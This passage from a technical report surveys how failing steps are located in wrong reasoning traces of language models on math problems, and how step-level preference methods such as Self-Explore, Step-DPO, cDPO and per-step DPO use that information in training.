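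Which of these steps to penalise depends on the purpose. If the goal is for the model to reach more right answers, discouraging the quintic detour makes more sense than discouraging an arithmetic slip that the model reliably catches. But an approach may be a dead end only because the model is still too weak to carry it out, and penalising it could steer the model away from a method it would need later. A validity rule avoids that risk, but it penalises some errors that did no harm.

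### Three kinds of failed trace

All of these rules can return a step even when no step is really to blame. Subhnil and colleagues measured how often this is a problem by sorting wrong traces into three types, using the highest value from each step on:

- In a *capability gap*, this value is 0.1 or less from the start, so the model never had a real chance.
- In a *single-step failure*, it starts above 0.1 and falls to 0.1 or less at some step. That step is the failing step under the no-recovery rule.
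- In a *near miss*, it stays above 0.1 to the end of the reasoning, and the answer is wrong anyway.

Subhnil and colleagues measure the last value at the end of the reasoning, before the model writes its answer. A model can reason well up to that point and still get the answer wrong on one attempt out of several, which makes near misses possible. They would be impossible under the convention used earlier in this report, which gives a finished wrong trace a value of 0.

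Two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, generated traces for 35,854 hard mathematics problems, usually four per problem. About 20% of the smaller model's traces and 17% of the larger model's were wrong. Rollouts started from the problem alone, from steps 1 and 2, and from every second step after that, with 8 rollouts per prefix, or 16 for some prefixes. The shares of the last two types in the table were calculated from their counts.

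| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong traces | 28,699 | 24,871 |
| Capability gaps | 55.6% | 53.2% |
| Single-step failures | 39.2% | 38.2% |
| Near misses | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| Median position of the failing step, as a share of the trace | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Failing step is also the first lowest-value step | 15.4% | 12.5% |

Under this definition, more than half of the wrong traces have no failing step, because the model had no chance of solving the problem from the start. Among the traces that did have a chance, single-step failures account for 88% for the smaller model and 82% for the larger one. So when a model fails a problem it can sometimes solve, there is usually a step after which it no longer has a chance of solving it.

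The step that the no-recovery rule picks may not have done most of the damage. If a trace's values go 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the rule picks the last step, even though every step lost the same amount. Subhnil and colleagues report that the highest remaining value just before the failing step was usually low, with a minority of traces above 0.25. So in most single-step failures, the trace was already unlikely to succeed before the failing step. The rule can name a step in 39% of wrong traces, but the share in which one step ruined a promising trace must be much smaller.

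The failing step may appear late partly because of how it is measured. With 8 rollouts, a single success gives a value of 0.125, which is above the threshold. A prefix with a true value of 0.05 gets at least one success about a third of the time, and each time this happens late in a trace, the measured failing step moves later. Long traces have more prefixes, so there are more chances for this to happen.

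The capability gaps are also uncertain because each rollout stopped at 4,096 tokens, while the models could write up to about 16,000 per trace. A problem that needs a long solution can therefore look unsolvable from the start only because the rollouts hit their limit. Subhnil and colleagues say that the types depend on the number of rollouts, the threshold and the token limits. The threshold matters least of these as long as it stays low. Moving it between 0.05 and 0.1 changed each type's share by less than two percentage points, but raising it to 0.15 turned some single-step failures into capability gaps.

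A second set of rollouts gives some idea of how stable the types are. Of the traces labelled in both sets, 815 were single-step failures in the second set. In the main set, 84 of these (about 10%) had a different type, nearly always a capability gap. The comparison only includes traces labelled as single-step failures in the second set, so it doesn't give an error rate for the other types.

The no-recovery rule and the lowest-value rule are not interchangeable, since they picked the same step in only about one in seven single-step failures (last row of the table). Subhnil and colleagues explain that zeros are common with few rollouts and that a success often follows later. The worked trace has this pattern, with a zero at step 4 and two successes after step 5. The first pit is usually also the first lowest value, so the first-pit rule would presumably differ from the no-recovery rule about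 as often. Traces that decline slowly at low values will produce several zeros before the last success, and each of those could be the first pit.

### How much of a failed trace is sound

Other studies locate the first error without checking whether the model could still have recovered. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 wrong traces from training runs to find the first incorrect step in each. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before it. The good prefix, meaning the steps before the first error, made up 34% of the trace on average. A method that penalises the whole trace would therefore penalise, on average, about a third of its steps for a later error.

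Liu and colleagues also tested whether the good prefixes were useful, on the 30 questions of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They had the model attempt each question 32 times, cut each wrong trace off at its first error, and sampled 32 rollouts from each good prefix that remained. On 8 questions, all 32 original attempts had failed but at least one good prefix led to a correct answer. They take this as evidence that the model often has the necessary knowledge but goes wrong partway through.

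The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the second stage uses more samples. If 32 attempts fail and each yields a good prefix, 32 rollouts from each prefix make 1,024 new attempts. On a question that the model solves once in 200 attempts, 32 attempts would all fail 85% of the time, while 1,024 would almost certainly include a success. The good prefixes may well have helped, but the model could have solved some of the 8 questions by starting over that many times. The result does show that the good prefixes hadn't ruined those traces.

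Yang and colleagues also found that errors often come after a lot of sound reasoning. They used a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to locate the first errors in their wrong traces, and over 60% of these came after step 50. However, they split the traces at line breaks, so a trace could have hundreds of steps, and step 50 may be well before the middle.

This number is hard to compare with the others because step sizes differ. If a line had 40 tokens on average, 50 lines would be 2,000 tokens, or at most five of the much longer steps that Subhnil and colleagues used. Measuring positions as a share of the trace avoids this problem, although a long block with an error in its last line still counts as a single bad step.

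The good prefix averages 34% of a trace, whereas the failing step comes 70% to 75% of the way through. We would expect a gap in this direction if reasoning models often still have a chance of success after their first error and lose it later. But the figures come from different traces and measure different things. Liu and colleagues trained models without a separate thinking phase, and their figure is a mean over all wrong traces, including those on problems the model could never solve. Subhnil and colleagues used thinking models, which have more room to correct themselves, and report a median over single-step failures only. Both rules would have to be applied to the same traces to show how long a model typically keeps a real chance of success after its first error.

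### Wrong traces in which every equation is true

*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) reports the most pessimistic measurement. Hegde tested LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a model Hegde calls weak by current standards, which solved only 27.8% of GSM8K test questions at its first attempt. A program extracted and checked every equation in the model's wrong traces. In 67.1% of those traces, all the equations were true.

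In one GSM8K question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for 2 dollars each, so the right answer is 18 dollars. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. All four equations are correct, but the first multiplies the eggs laid by the number eaten, which makes no sense. Hegde sorted 1,068 failures from the training questions by type. The two largest types, wrong plans like this one and misread questions, together made up 47.5%.

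The remaining 32.9% of the failures contained false equations, and in about half of these the first step was already false. So at most about 16% of all failures had a sound part before a false equation that the program could locate. Hegde concludes that the other 84% contain nothing worth keeping, so repairing them means starting again.

The measurement doesn't fully support this conclusion, because a trace can start well, go wrong in its plan and still contain only true equations. If the model had forgotten the muffins and written 16 − 3 = 13 and 13 × 2 = 26, both equations would be true and the first step would be right. The program would have found no error, but a human judge would have kept step 1 and blamed step 2. So the 16% is a limit on what a check of equations can find, and it doesn't contradict the 88% of Liu and colleagues, who looked for incorrect steps of any kind.

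Hegde also trained a detector to predict from the text whether a trace was wrong, using features such as the share of true equations and whether the trace used the numbers in the question. On the test questions, it flagged 12% of the traces with a wrong plan and 18.3% of the correct traces. A second test, which worked better on such failures, treated the trace as a small program, changed one number in the question, and compared the program's new answer with the model's answer to the changed question. The answers differed for 81.4% of the traces with a wrong plan or a misread question, but also for 45.5% of the correct traces, because the model often got the changed question wrong. This test judges the whole trace, so it doesn't locate a failing step.

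Rollouts can in principle locate a planning error, because the chance of success should fall when the model commits to the bad plan. A misreading is harder to locate. If the model misreads the question in the same way on nearly every attempt, its chance of success is low before it writes anything, and the trace reflects a capability gap. No step caused the misreading, although the words that reveal it may appear in step 1 or step 4.

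Knowing what kind of error the model had made helped only a little. Hegde gave the model a second attempt at the 1,068 questions, with worked examples chosen to fit a diagnosis of the first failure. This recovered 18.5% of them, compared with 15.1% for a second attempt without the diagnosis, a statistically significant difference. The diagnosis gave the type of failure and the model rewrote its answer from the beginning, so the experiment doesn't test keeping the good prefix and replacing one step.

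The benefit nearly disappeared on the test questions, where the diagnosis was right only 59% of the time. The detector flagged 540 traces, of which 473 were wrong. A second attempt fixed 58 of the wrong answers but made 50 of the 67 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 8 questions out of 1,319. Hegde estimates that even a perfect detector with the same 540 retries would have gained only about 66 questions, because the model rarely succeeded on a question it had just failed.

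The table puts the measurements of this section side by side.

| Study | Model and problems | What counts as the error | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Mistral-7B on MATH | first step with no successful rollout | at step 1.9 on average with 4 rollouts, at 3.1 with 32 |
| Subhnil and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and 8B in thinking mode, hard problems | first step after which the value stays at or below 0.1 | 70% and 75% of the way through (medians) |
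| Liu and colleagues | wrong traces from training runs | first incorrect step | after 34% of the steps on average |
| Yang and colleagues | traces with up to hundreds of lines | first error found by Gemini 2.5 Pro | after line 50 in over 60% of traces |
| Hegde | LLaMA-2-7B-chat on GSM8K | first false equation | after a sound part in at most 16% of failures |

Model strength and solution length probably explain much of the spread. Mistral-7B solved only about 17% of MATH even after training, so its values start low and zeros appear within the first few steps. LLaMA-2-7B-chat writes short solutions to grade-school problems and often makes an error in the first line. The Qwen3 models write far longer traces and solve more of their problems, which leaves more room for correct work before an error and for recovery after it. Results from the older models are therefore a poor guide to how much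 of a current model's failed trace is worth keeping.

### Failures that another attempt fixes

Whether a failure has a single cause depends partly on what would fix it. In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) compared plain retries with four ways of intervening while the model generates text. One makes sampling more random at a chosen position. The other three mix the model's next-token predictions with those of the version from before post-training, at a chosen position, a random position or every position. A retry can draw a different token by chance, but it doesn't change which token is most likely, whereas mixing can.

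One study tested mainly Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, graduate-level science questions and predicting what code does. Each model attempted each problem ten times. For 1,423 problems with at least one failure, the study recorded which interventions led to a correct answer. Retrying was good enough for 43% of the problems, and no intervention produced a correct answer for another 20%. For the remaining 37%, a retry succeeded at most half of the time and some other intervention did better by at least five percentage points.

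The 43% is only loosely related to the 44% to 47% of wrong traces in which Subhnil and colleagues found some chance of success, although the figures are close. Islah and colleagues count problems instead of traces, and a problem enters their pool after a single failure in ten attempts. Easy problems that the model occasionally gets wrong therefore raise the share that a retry can fix. This also helps explain why retries did so much better here than the 15.1% that Hegde measured with a much weaker model.

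Retries also can't separate single-step failures from near misses. In both types, the model had a reasonable chance of solving the problem at some point in the trace, so another attempt from the start will often succeed. A successful retry shows that the model can solve it, but not whether the failed trace went wrong at one step or gradually.

The position experiment tests more directly whether one place in the trace is to blame. If a failure comes from one bad decision, intervening there should work better than intervening elsewhere. Islah and colleagues compared a position chosen by a detector with a random position at the same mixing strength. The two choices were practically interchangeable, and the random position was the best single intervention overall. With three tries per problem, it rescued 879 problems, compared with 860 for retries. Either their detector misses the decisive point,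 or many of these failures don't have one.

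## Preference pairs built around the failing step

Once a rule has identified the failing step, a training method must turn that information into a training signal. Much of the early work used DPO, which normally rejects the whole incorrect trace. When the failing step is known, the method can reject only part of the trace. Methods differ in how much text they reject and what they use as the preferred alternative.

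### How Self-Explore builds a pair

The first-pit rule comes from Self-Explore, a method by Hwang and colleagues. It starts from ordinary outcome-level pairs. An SFT policy samples 100 traces per training problem, and the answer check sorts them into correct and incorrect. Rejection fine-tuning on the correct traces produces an RFT model, which serves as both the starting point and the reference model for DPO. Each correct trace is then paired with the incorrect trace for the same problem whose text differs from it most.

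Once rollouts from the RFT model have located the first pit in the wrong trace, the method rebuilds the pair around it:

1. The problem and all steps before the pit become the new input.
2. The pit alone becomes the rejected text.
3. A correct rollout from the step before the pit, kept whole up to its final answer, becomes the chosen text.

The chosen text requires no extra sampling, because the step before the first pit must have had at least one correct rollout. If the pit is the first step, the original correct trace serves as the chosen text.

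In the baker problem, the input would be the problem plus the lines about 96 and 90 rolls. The rejected text would be "90 rolls in bags of 5 make 16 bags". The chosen text would start with 18 bags, then get 72 dollars, and end with a profit of 42 dollars.

DPO only changes the probability of the two continuations of the input, so steps in the input get no penalty. Hwang and colleagues argue that the steps before the pit should not be penalized because they caused no harm. They also avoid penalizing the steps after the pit, because these may be sound given what came before. For example, "16 bags at 4 dollars bring in 64 dollars" is a correct multiplication. Making it less likely could teach the model to write steps that don't follow from the previous line, and they worry that this would make its reasoning less coherent.

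Hwang and colleagues had seen a related problem in their first DPO runs, where the rejected traces still included the closing statement of the answer. The trained models often ended with random answers that contradicted their own reasoning, so they removed the closing statement from all rejected texts.

### Results and ablations

Self-Explore beat supervised fine-tuning on all three 7-billion-parameter models tested. On GSM8K, the gain was 13.19 percentage points for Mistral, 10.23 for Llemma and 11.30 for DeepSeek-Math. On MATH, the gains were 1.98, 3.16 and 3.54 points, respectively. These gains include the effect of rejection fine-tuning, so comparing kinds of preference pairs is more informative about the failing step. The table gives DeepSeek-Math's accuracy after DPO on four kinds of pairs. In the last three rows, the input includes the steps before the pit.

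| Chosen text | Rejected text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete correct trace | complete wrong trace | 74.83 | 34.92 |
| complete correct continuation | the pit and everything after it | 75.89 | 36.82 |
| first step of a correct continuation | the pit alone | 75.74 | 35.76 |
| complete correct continuation | the pit alone | 78.47 | 37.68 |

The full method gains 3.64 points over outcome-level pairs on GSM8K and 2.76 on MATH. On MATH, the RFT model scored 34.82 before DPO, so the outcome-level pairs had added almost nothing. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference between two runs is about 1.6 points on GSM8K (1,319 test problems) and 1.0 on MATH (5,000). Both gains are more than twice the standard error, but most of the differences between the other rows are smaller than that.

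The third row best isolates the effect of penalizing one step, because it compares one good step with one bad step. This setup keeps only about a quarter of the gain on GSM8K and 30% on MATH, and neither remaining gain is distinguishable from chance. Much of the benefit therefore seems to depend on the chosen text being a whole solution that continues from the model's own steps. The model is learning from a new correct example as well as from a penalty.

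Also rejecting the later steps lowers the score by 2.58 points on GSM8K but only 0.86 on MATH, so the evidence for not rejecting them is weaker than the argument for it. The benefit of not rejecting the earlier steps is harder to isolate, because the first two rows differ in both the input and the chosen text, which in the second row comes from the RFT model's rollouts.

For Mistral, the rollouts used to explore 39,000 wrong traces took only 2.7 of the pipeline's 41.2 GPU-hours. But the solutions were short, and rollouts would take much more compute on traces with hundreds of steps.

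Preference training also made solutions less varied. When Hwang and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per MATH problem, the models trained with DPO or Self-Explore showed less variety than those trained only on correct solutions. The improvement is mainly in single attempts, since with majority voting the RFT model overtook Self-Explore at 6 samples and the SFT model did so at 15.

### Why more rollouts made no difference

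Four rollouts per step give very noisy labels, so more rollouts might produce a better model. Hwang and colleagues tested this with Mistral.

| Rollouts per step | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 70.96 | 69.90 | 70.81 | 70.05 |
| Accuracy on MATH | 17.48 | 17.40 | 17.44 | 17.10 |

The extra rollouts moved the average pit to a later step, but accuracy stayed level or fell slightly. The changes are all small enough that they could be due to chance.

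One reason may be that a misplaced pit can still make a useful pair. Suppose step 2 has a value of 0.2 and all four rollouts from it happen to fail. The pair then has step 2 as the rejected response and a continuation from step 1 that reached the answer as the preferred one. Step 2 could still have led to the answer, but the model learns to prefer a route that worked over one that works a fifth of the time. The pair does harm only if the rejected step is better than the alternative. Good steps seldom get marked as pits, since four rollouts from a high-value step rarely all fail. DPO also trains on tens of thousands of pairs, which averages out some of the remaining errors.

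The test may also have been too weak to show a benefit. Self-Explore gained less than two points over supervised fine-tuning for Mistral on MATH, so better labels had little room to improve the result. The pit came at step 1.86 on average, which left an average of less than one earlier step per pair to exclude from the penalty.

A comparison of explorers (the models that locate the pit and write the chosen text) supports the same conclusion. Mistral trained on 5,800 pairs scored 68.46% on GSM8K when its own RFT model was the explorer, and 66.79% when the explorer was DeepSeek-Math, a stronger solver. With GPT-4, which identified the first wrong step directly and wrote a correction, it scored 69.14%, or nine more test questions correct than with its own RFT model. Outcome-level DPO at the same scale scored 66.64%.

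These results suggest that training on step-level pairs still works on short solutions despite a fair amount of label noise. They don't show whether the location of the rejected step matters, which would require a comparison with pairs that reject a random step. They also don't carry over easily to long traces, where false zeros are more likely. For example, wrongly placing the pit at step 3 leaves a real error at step 15 out of the training data.

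### Step-DPO: a judge finds the first error

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) uses the first-invalid-step rule instead of rollouts. The prompt makes the model number its steps. For each trace with a wrong answer, a person or GPT-4 checks the steps in order and stops at the first error, which becomes the rejected text. The original model then continues from the sound steps before the error, and a correct next step from these continuations becomes the chosen text. The loss is the ordinary DPO loss with the sound steps added to the input, as in Self-Explore.

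Training on about 10,000 such pairs for fewer than 500 steps raised MATH accuracy by nearly 3 points for models with over 70 billion parameters. After this training, Qwen2-72B-Instruct reached 70.8% on MATH and 94.0% on GSM8K, ahead of GPT-4-1106 and other closed models of the time.

These pairs contrast one step with one step, the design that did poorly in the ablation by Hwang and colleagues. The two results are hard to reconcile because the models differ tenfold in size and the labels come from different sources. The results may differ because a 72-billion-parameter model can usually finish a solution once it has taken the right step, so it gains less from training on the rest, while a 7-billion-parameter model may need the whole example.

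Lai and colleagues also found that steps written by the model itself work better as chosen text than steps written by people or GPT-4. They attribute this to the unfamiliar style of outside text. The weak result with DeepSeek-Math as an explorer for Mistral fits this explanation. GPT-4's good result in the same experiment fits less well, although GPT-4 was instructed to keep the style of the earlier steps.

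The main drawback of this design is its reliance on a strong judge, which later users have sometimes replaced. For example, the Step-DPO baseline in the 2026 paper *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* gets its step labels from a *Math-Shepherd* reward model, so its error labels ultimately come from rollouts.

### cDPO: weights for single tokens

A step can contain dozens of harmless words and one bad one, so Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, looked for the token at which a trace fails. They sampled 64 rollouts after every token of a wrong trace. The critical token is the first one with no correct rollout, provided that every later token has a success rate below 5%. They tested 100 wrong Llama-3-8B traces on training problems from each of MATH and GSM8K, and found a critical token in all 100 MATH traces and 99 of the GSM8K traces.

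In one example, the critical token is "owed". Every rollout that continued from it failed, but success became much more likely when the model had to write another word there, such as "paid". Across the sampled traces, banning the critical token and continuing from the same place gave a correct answer about 30% of the time. Over 90% of the traces had at least one success in 64 attempts.

People also marked the erroneous token in each trace. It differed from the critical token in 65% of the GSM8K traces and 87% of the MATH traces. This comparison is strict because a critical token one word away from the marked error counts as a mismatch. The two tokens would fall in the same step more often than they match exactly. Still, the mismatches are consistent with the gap between validity and value described earlier. On MATH, the critical token came before the marked error 56 times and after it 31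 times.

Sampling 64 rollouts per token is far too expensive for a training set, so Lin and colleagues estimate the critical tokens by comparing two fine-tuned models. They train a positive model on correct traces and a negative model on common kinds of wrong traces. Each token $y_t$ of a wrong trace gets a score $s_t$ from the probabilities that the two models give it:

$$\log s_t = (1+\beta)\log P^{+}(y_t) - \beta \log P^{-}(y_t) - \log Z$$

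$Z$ makes the scores of all possible tokens at that position add up to 1, and β here controls the strength of the contrast. A low score marks a likely critical token. The DPO loss then weights each token of the rejected trace by $1-s_t$ and weights the chosen trace as usual. On GSM8K, the scoring took as little as 0.002% of the computation that rollouts would need.

Suppose only "16" and "18" can follow "90 rolls in bags of 5 make". The positive model gives "16" a probability of 0.1, and the negative model gives it 0.6. With β = 1, the unnormalised scores are 0.1²/0.6 ≈ 0.017 for "16" and 0.9²/0.4 ≈ 2.03 for "18". The normalised score of "16" is about 0.01, so it gets nearly the full penalty. If both models give a word a probability of 0.95, its normalised score is 0.95 and it gets only 5% of the penalty.

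However, the formula gives large weights to surprising words as well as harmful ones. Where the two models agree completely, $s_t$ equals the token's probability, so a harmless but unusual word with a probability of 0.1 under both models gets 90% of the full penalty, almost as much as the wrong number.

The resulting method, cDPO, outperformed the other DPO variants Lin and colleagues tested on Llama-3 8B and 70B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. *TIS-DPO* also derives token weights from a pair of contrasting models, but it weights both the chosen and the rejected text. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) uses cDPO as a baseline on newer small models, and *CEPO* (2026) uses a similar contrast in reinforcement learning.

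### From pairs to advantage-weighted reinforcement learning

All these methods choose their pairs by a plausible rule of thumb. According to Theorem 6.1 of Setlur and colleagues, DPO trained on ideal step-level pairs would learn the same policy as *advantage-weighted reinforcement learning*. That method fine-tunes a model on its own sampled steps but weights each step by $\exp(A/\beta)$, where $A$ is its step advantage, so steps that raise the continuation value count for more than steps that lower it.

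To see why, take one prefix $s$. The SFT policy writes step $a$ next with probability $\pi_{\text{sft}}(a\mid s)$, and $A(a)$ is the advantage of that step. Draw two steps $a_1$ and $a_2$ from the SFT policy, and label $a_1$ as the chosen one with probability

$$q = \sigma\big(A(a_1) - A(a_2)\big)$$

Both texts have the same prefix, so its probability cancels in the DPO loss. What remains is the margin between the two steps:

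$$m = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_1\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(a_1\mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_2\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(a_2\mid s)}$$

Averaged over the random label, the loss for this pair is

$$-\,q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$$

Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - q$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = q$, which means $m = A(a_1) - A(a_2)$. This can hold for every pair at once only if $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{sft}})$ equals the advantage plus a constant that doesn't depend on the step. Solving for π gives

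$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{sft}}(a\mid s)\,\exp(A(a)/\beta)}{Z(s)}$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Advantage-weighted reinforcement learning maximises, at the same prefix,

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{sft}}(a\mid s)\,\exp(A(a)/\beta)\,\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

A weighted sum of log-probabilities is largest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights. The weights here are $\pi_{\text{sft}}\exp(A/\beta)$, so the best policy is again $\pi^*$. Repeating the argument for every prefix gives the theorem.

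This derivation follows the proof, which draws both steps from the SFT policy and labels them by their advantages. The theorem as stated instead draws the preferred step directly from $q$. *GPO* (2025) restates the result with both steps drawn from the reference policy.

In the baker problem, the value after step 2 is 0.45. Suppose the model then writes "18 bags" or "16 bags" with probability 0.5 each, leading to values of 0.85 and 0.05 respectively. The advantages are +0.40 and −0.40. With β = 0.3, which Setlur and colleagues used for GSM8K, the ideal policy writes "18 bags" with probability 0.935. With β = 0.1, which they used for MATH, the probability is 0.9997.

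Under the theorem, "18 bags" wins with probability σ(0.8), or only 69% of the time, because its win rate has to reflect how much better the step is. In practice, researchers always label the better step as chosen, so $q$ equals 1 and the loss has no finite minimum. The loss keeps falling as the rejected step becomes less likely, until training ends, whether that step lowered the value by 0.05 or by 0.8. Hwang and colleagues saw a sign of this when their models soon ranked the chosen text above the rejected text in nearly all training pairs.

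### The gap between the theorem and the algorithm

The theorem also needs the two texts to share a prefix, and the published algorithm doesn't provide this. In Algorithm 1, Setlur and colleagues pair a complete correct solution with the wrong trace cut off after its failing step $c$. The input is the problem alone. DPO then lowers

$$\beta\sum_{i=1}^{c} \log\frac{\pi(\hat y_i\mid x,\hat y_{1:i-1})}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(\hat y_i\mid x,\hat y_{1:i-1})}$$

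and this sum includes every sound step before the failing one. The cut spares the steps after the error but not those before it. In the baker trace, the lines about 96 and 90 rolls would lose probability along with the line about 16 bags.

Similar lines in the correct solution offset part of the penalty, as in ordinary DPO. The correct solution may also come from GPT-4 or Gemini 1.5 Pro, whereas the theorem assumes that both steps are sampled from the SFT policy.

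The experiments behind the reported eightfold saving in training data could have used either version of the loss. The appendix says the DPO data follow the procedure of Hwang and colleagues, which would protect the sound steps by putting them in the input. But it doesn't mention masking these steps (leaving them out of the loss), and the main text describes the same unmasked pairs as Algorithm 1.

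One of their experiments does use pairs with a shared prefix. A small GPT-2 model has to find a path through a star-shaped graph, and each pair consists of the steps with the highest and lowest estimated advantage. This is much closer to the theorem, although the better step is always labeled as preferred.

The difference may not matter much for short solutions, which have few steps before the error, but it could matter a lot for long traces. If the first error comes a third of the way through a 30-step trace, the rejected text contains about ten sound steps and one faulty one. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), DPO also tends to lower the probability of rejected text faster than it raises that of chosen text. Similar lines in the chosen solution may therefore not offset the drop in the sound steps' probability.

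The table compares the designs.

| Design | What locates the error | Chosen text | Rejected text | Sound steps before the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-level DPO | nothing | complete correct trace | complete wrong trace | penalised |
| Self-Explore, Hwang and colleagues | four rollouts per step | complete correct continuation | the pit | in the input |
| Step-DPO, Lai and colleagues | a person or GPT-4 | one correct step | first wrong step | in the input |
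| cDPO, Lin and colleagues | two contrasting models | complete correct trace | complete wrong trace, weighted by token | penalised lightly if both models expect them |
| Algorithm 1, Setlur and colleagues | lowest best-of-5 value | complete correct solution | wrong trace up to the failing step | penalised, as written |
| Theorem 6.1, Setlur and colleagues | step advantages | one sampled step | another sampled step | shared, so they cancel |

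### Later designs

Several later methods try to recover the information that a fixed label leaves out. *CPL* (2024) notes that the difference in advantage varies greatly from pair to pair and adds the estimated advantages to the DPO loss. *TPO* (2024) adjusts each step's reward by how closely the step is related to its paired step, so that training concentrates on the steps that best distinguish the two texts.

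*Full-Step-DPO* (2025) uses a PRM to score every step and includes all the scores in the loss, rather than singling out one failing step. This suits traces that lose their chance of success gradually, where any rule for choosing one step is somewhat arbitrary. However, training then depends on the PRM's accuracy at every step, including on hard problems, where PRMs trained on rollout labels were weak at finding errors.

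*GPO* also tests DPO built around critical steps, and this version beat ordinary DPO on all seven reported scores, by 1.1 to 6.7 points. *GPO* presents its theorem for a conceptual variant that compares steps at every point of the trace. As with Setlur and colleagues, the theorem doesn't describe the training that produced the scores.

*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) surveys stepwise methods, including Step-Controlled DPO, which generates wrong solutions whose errors begin at a step fixed in advance. The failing step is then known without rollouts or a judge, but these deliberate errors may not resemble the ones the model makes on its own.

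*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes CausalFlow, a method for models that act as agents over many steps. It changes individual steps to find which one caused the failure, then pairs the faulty step with a validated correction. A successful correction is more direct evidence of the cause than a run of failed rollouts, because it shows that changing that one step was enough to change the outcome.

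## How much training data per-step negatives save

The step-level pairs described in the last section raise accuracy by a few percentage points on a fixed set of problems. Setlur and colleagues (2024) also found that supervised fine-tuning would need eight times as many problems to match the accuracy of training with *per-step negatives*, which are examples that penalise the failing step of a wrong trace. Their experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B.

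### The scaling experiment

The team began by making new problems. They showed a stronger model a random problem and solution from GSM8K or MATH, and asked it to write a similar problem and solve it. GPT-4-turbo supplied five problems for every one from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team assumed that the solutions were correct and removed only duplicates, badly formatted answers and obvious failures. For each benchmark they built training sets of 8,000 to 128,000 problems, and they compared three ways of training on them:

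1. In SFT, the base model learns from the stronger models' solutions.
2. In RFT, the SFT policy attempts each problem 100 times, and the base model learns from up to four correct and dissimilar traces per problem.
3. In *per-step DPO*, the SFT policy trains on preference pairs made from its own wrong traces.

For per-step DPO, eight wrong traces per problem were scored with a single draw from the best-of-5 policy after each step, so every value was either 1 or 0. The first pit was the first step with the lowest value. Every wrong trace has one if the line with the wrong answer counts as a step. With only five samples per step, some of these pits will be false zeros, where a correct answer was still reachable but none of the samples reached it.

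The pairs follow Part 1 of Algorithm 1, which matches a correct trace with the portion of an incorrect trace up to the failing step. The eightfold figure is based only on Part 1.

With SFT, the test error fell slowly as the number of problems $D$ grew, roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH. RFT had a lower error at every size and matched SFT trained on twice as many problems. Per-step DPO had a still lower error, matching SFT trained on eight times as many. The team measured RFT only on DeepSeek-Math, but per-step DPO also beat SFT on Llama-2. Per-step DPO also solved more problems within five attempts, even though the step values already came from a best-of-5 policy.

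The factor of eight includes the factor of two from RFT, because per-step DPO takes its correct traces from the RFT data. Adding the incorrect traces therefore multiplies the value of the data by about four.

### How to read the multiple

On a graph of test error against the number of training problems, the vertical distance between the SFT and per-step DPO curves is the gain in accuracy. The multiple compares the curves horizontally. It is the number of problems at which SFT reaches a given error, divided by the number at which per-step DPO reaches the same error.

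The table shows two SFT curves. The errors at 16,000 problems are invented, and the others follow from the two exponents.

| Training problems | SFT error on MATH | SFT error on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| 32,000 | 58.0% | 24.3% |
| 64,000 | 56.0% | 21.9% |
| 128,000 | 54.1% | 19.8% |

If per-step DPO trained on 16,000 problems has an error of 54.1% on MATH, it matches SFT trained on 128,000, eight times as many. Accuracy improves by 5.9 points.

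When the SFT error is proportional to $D^{-\alpha}$, the multiple is

$$m = \left(\frac{E_{\text{SFT}}}{E_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

where $E_{\text{SFT}}$ and $E_{\text{new}}$ are the errors of the two methods on the same number of problems. On MATH, $1/\alpha$ is 20, so the formula raises a ratio close to 1 to the twentieth power. Cutting the error by a tenth is then worth about eight times the data. On GSM8K, where $1/\alpha$ is about 6.7, the same relative cut is worth only twice the data. The flatter the SFT curve, the less each extra problem helps, and the more problems it takes to match even a modest improvement.

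The same formula magnifies noise. In the example, shifting the error of per-step DPO in either direction by one standard error of the difference between two runs (about 1 point on MATH and 1.6 on GSM8K) changes the multiple from 8 to 5.5 or 11.5 on MATH, and to 4.7 or 13.9 on GSM8K. Setlur and colleagues give no error bars because they couldn't afford to repeat their most expensive runs. They argue that trends across several data sizes make up for this. The trends are good evidence for the order of the methods, since chance is unlikely to put per-step DPO ahead at every size, but they are weaker evidence that the multiple is eight.

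Another limit is that the largest SFT run used 128,000 problems, so an eightfold gap can be observed directly only for per-step DPO on 16,000 problems or fewer. Estimating the gap at larger sizes requires extrapolating the SFT curve.

The earlier Self-Explore results offer a rough check, because Hwang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Math with nearly the same method. With the exponents above, their gains over SFT would be equivalent to using about 17 times as much data on GSM8K and 3 times as much on MATH. Eight lies between these two multiples, though the exponents come from synthetic problems and may not fit their data.

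### Is the step level responsible?

Unlike SFT, per-step DPO uses the model's own traces, including incorrect ones, and cuts them at a particular step. The control runs help separate the effects of these differences.

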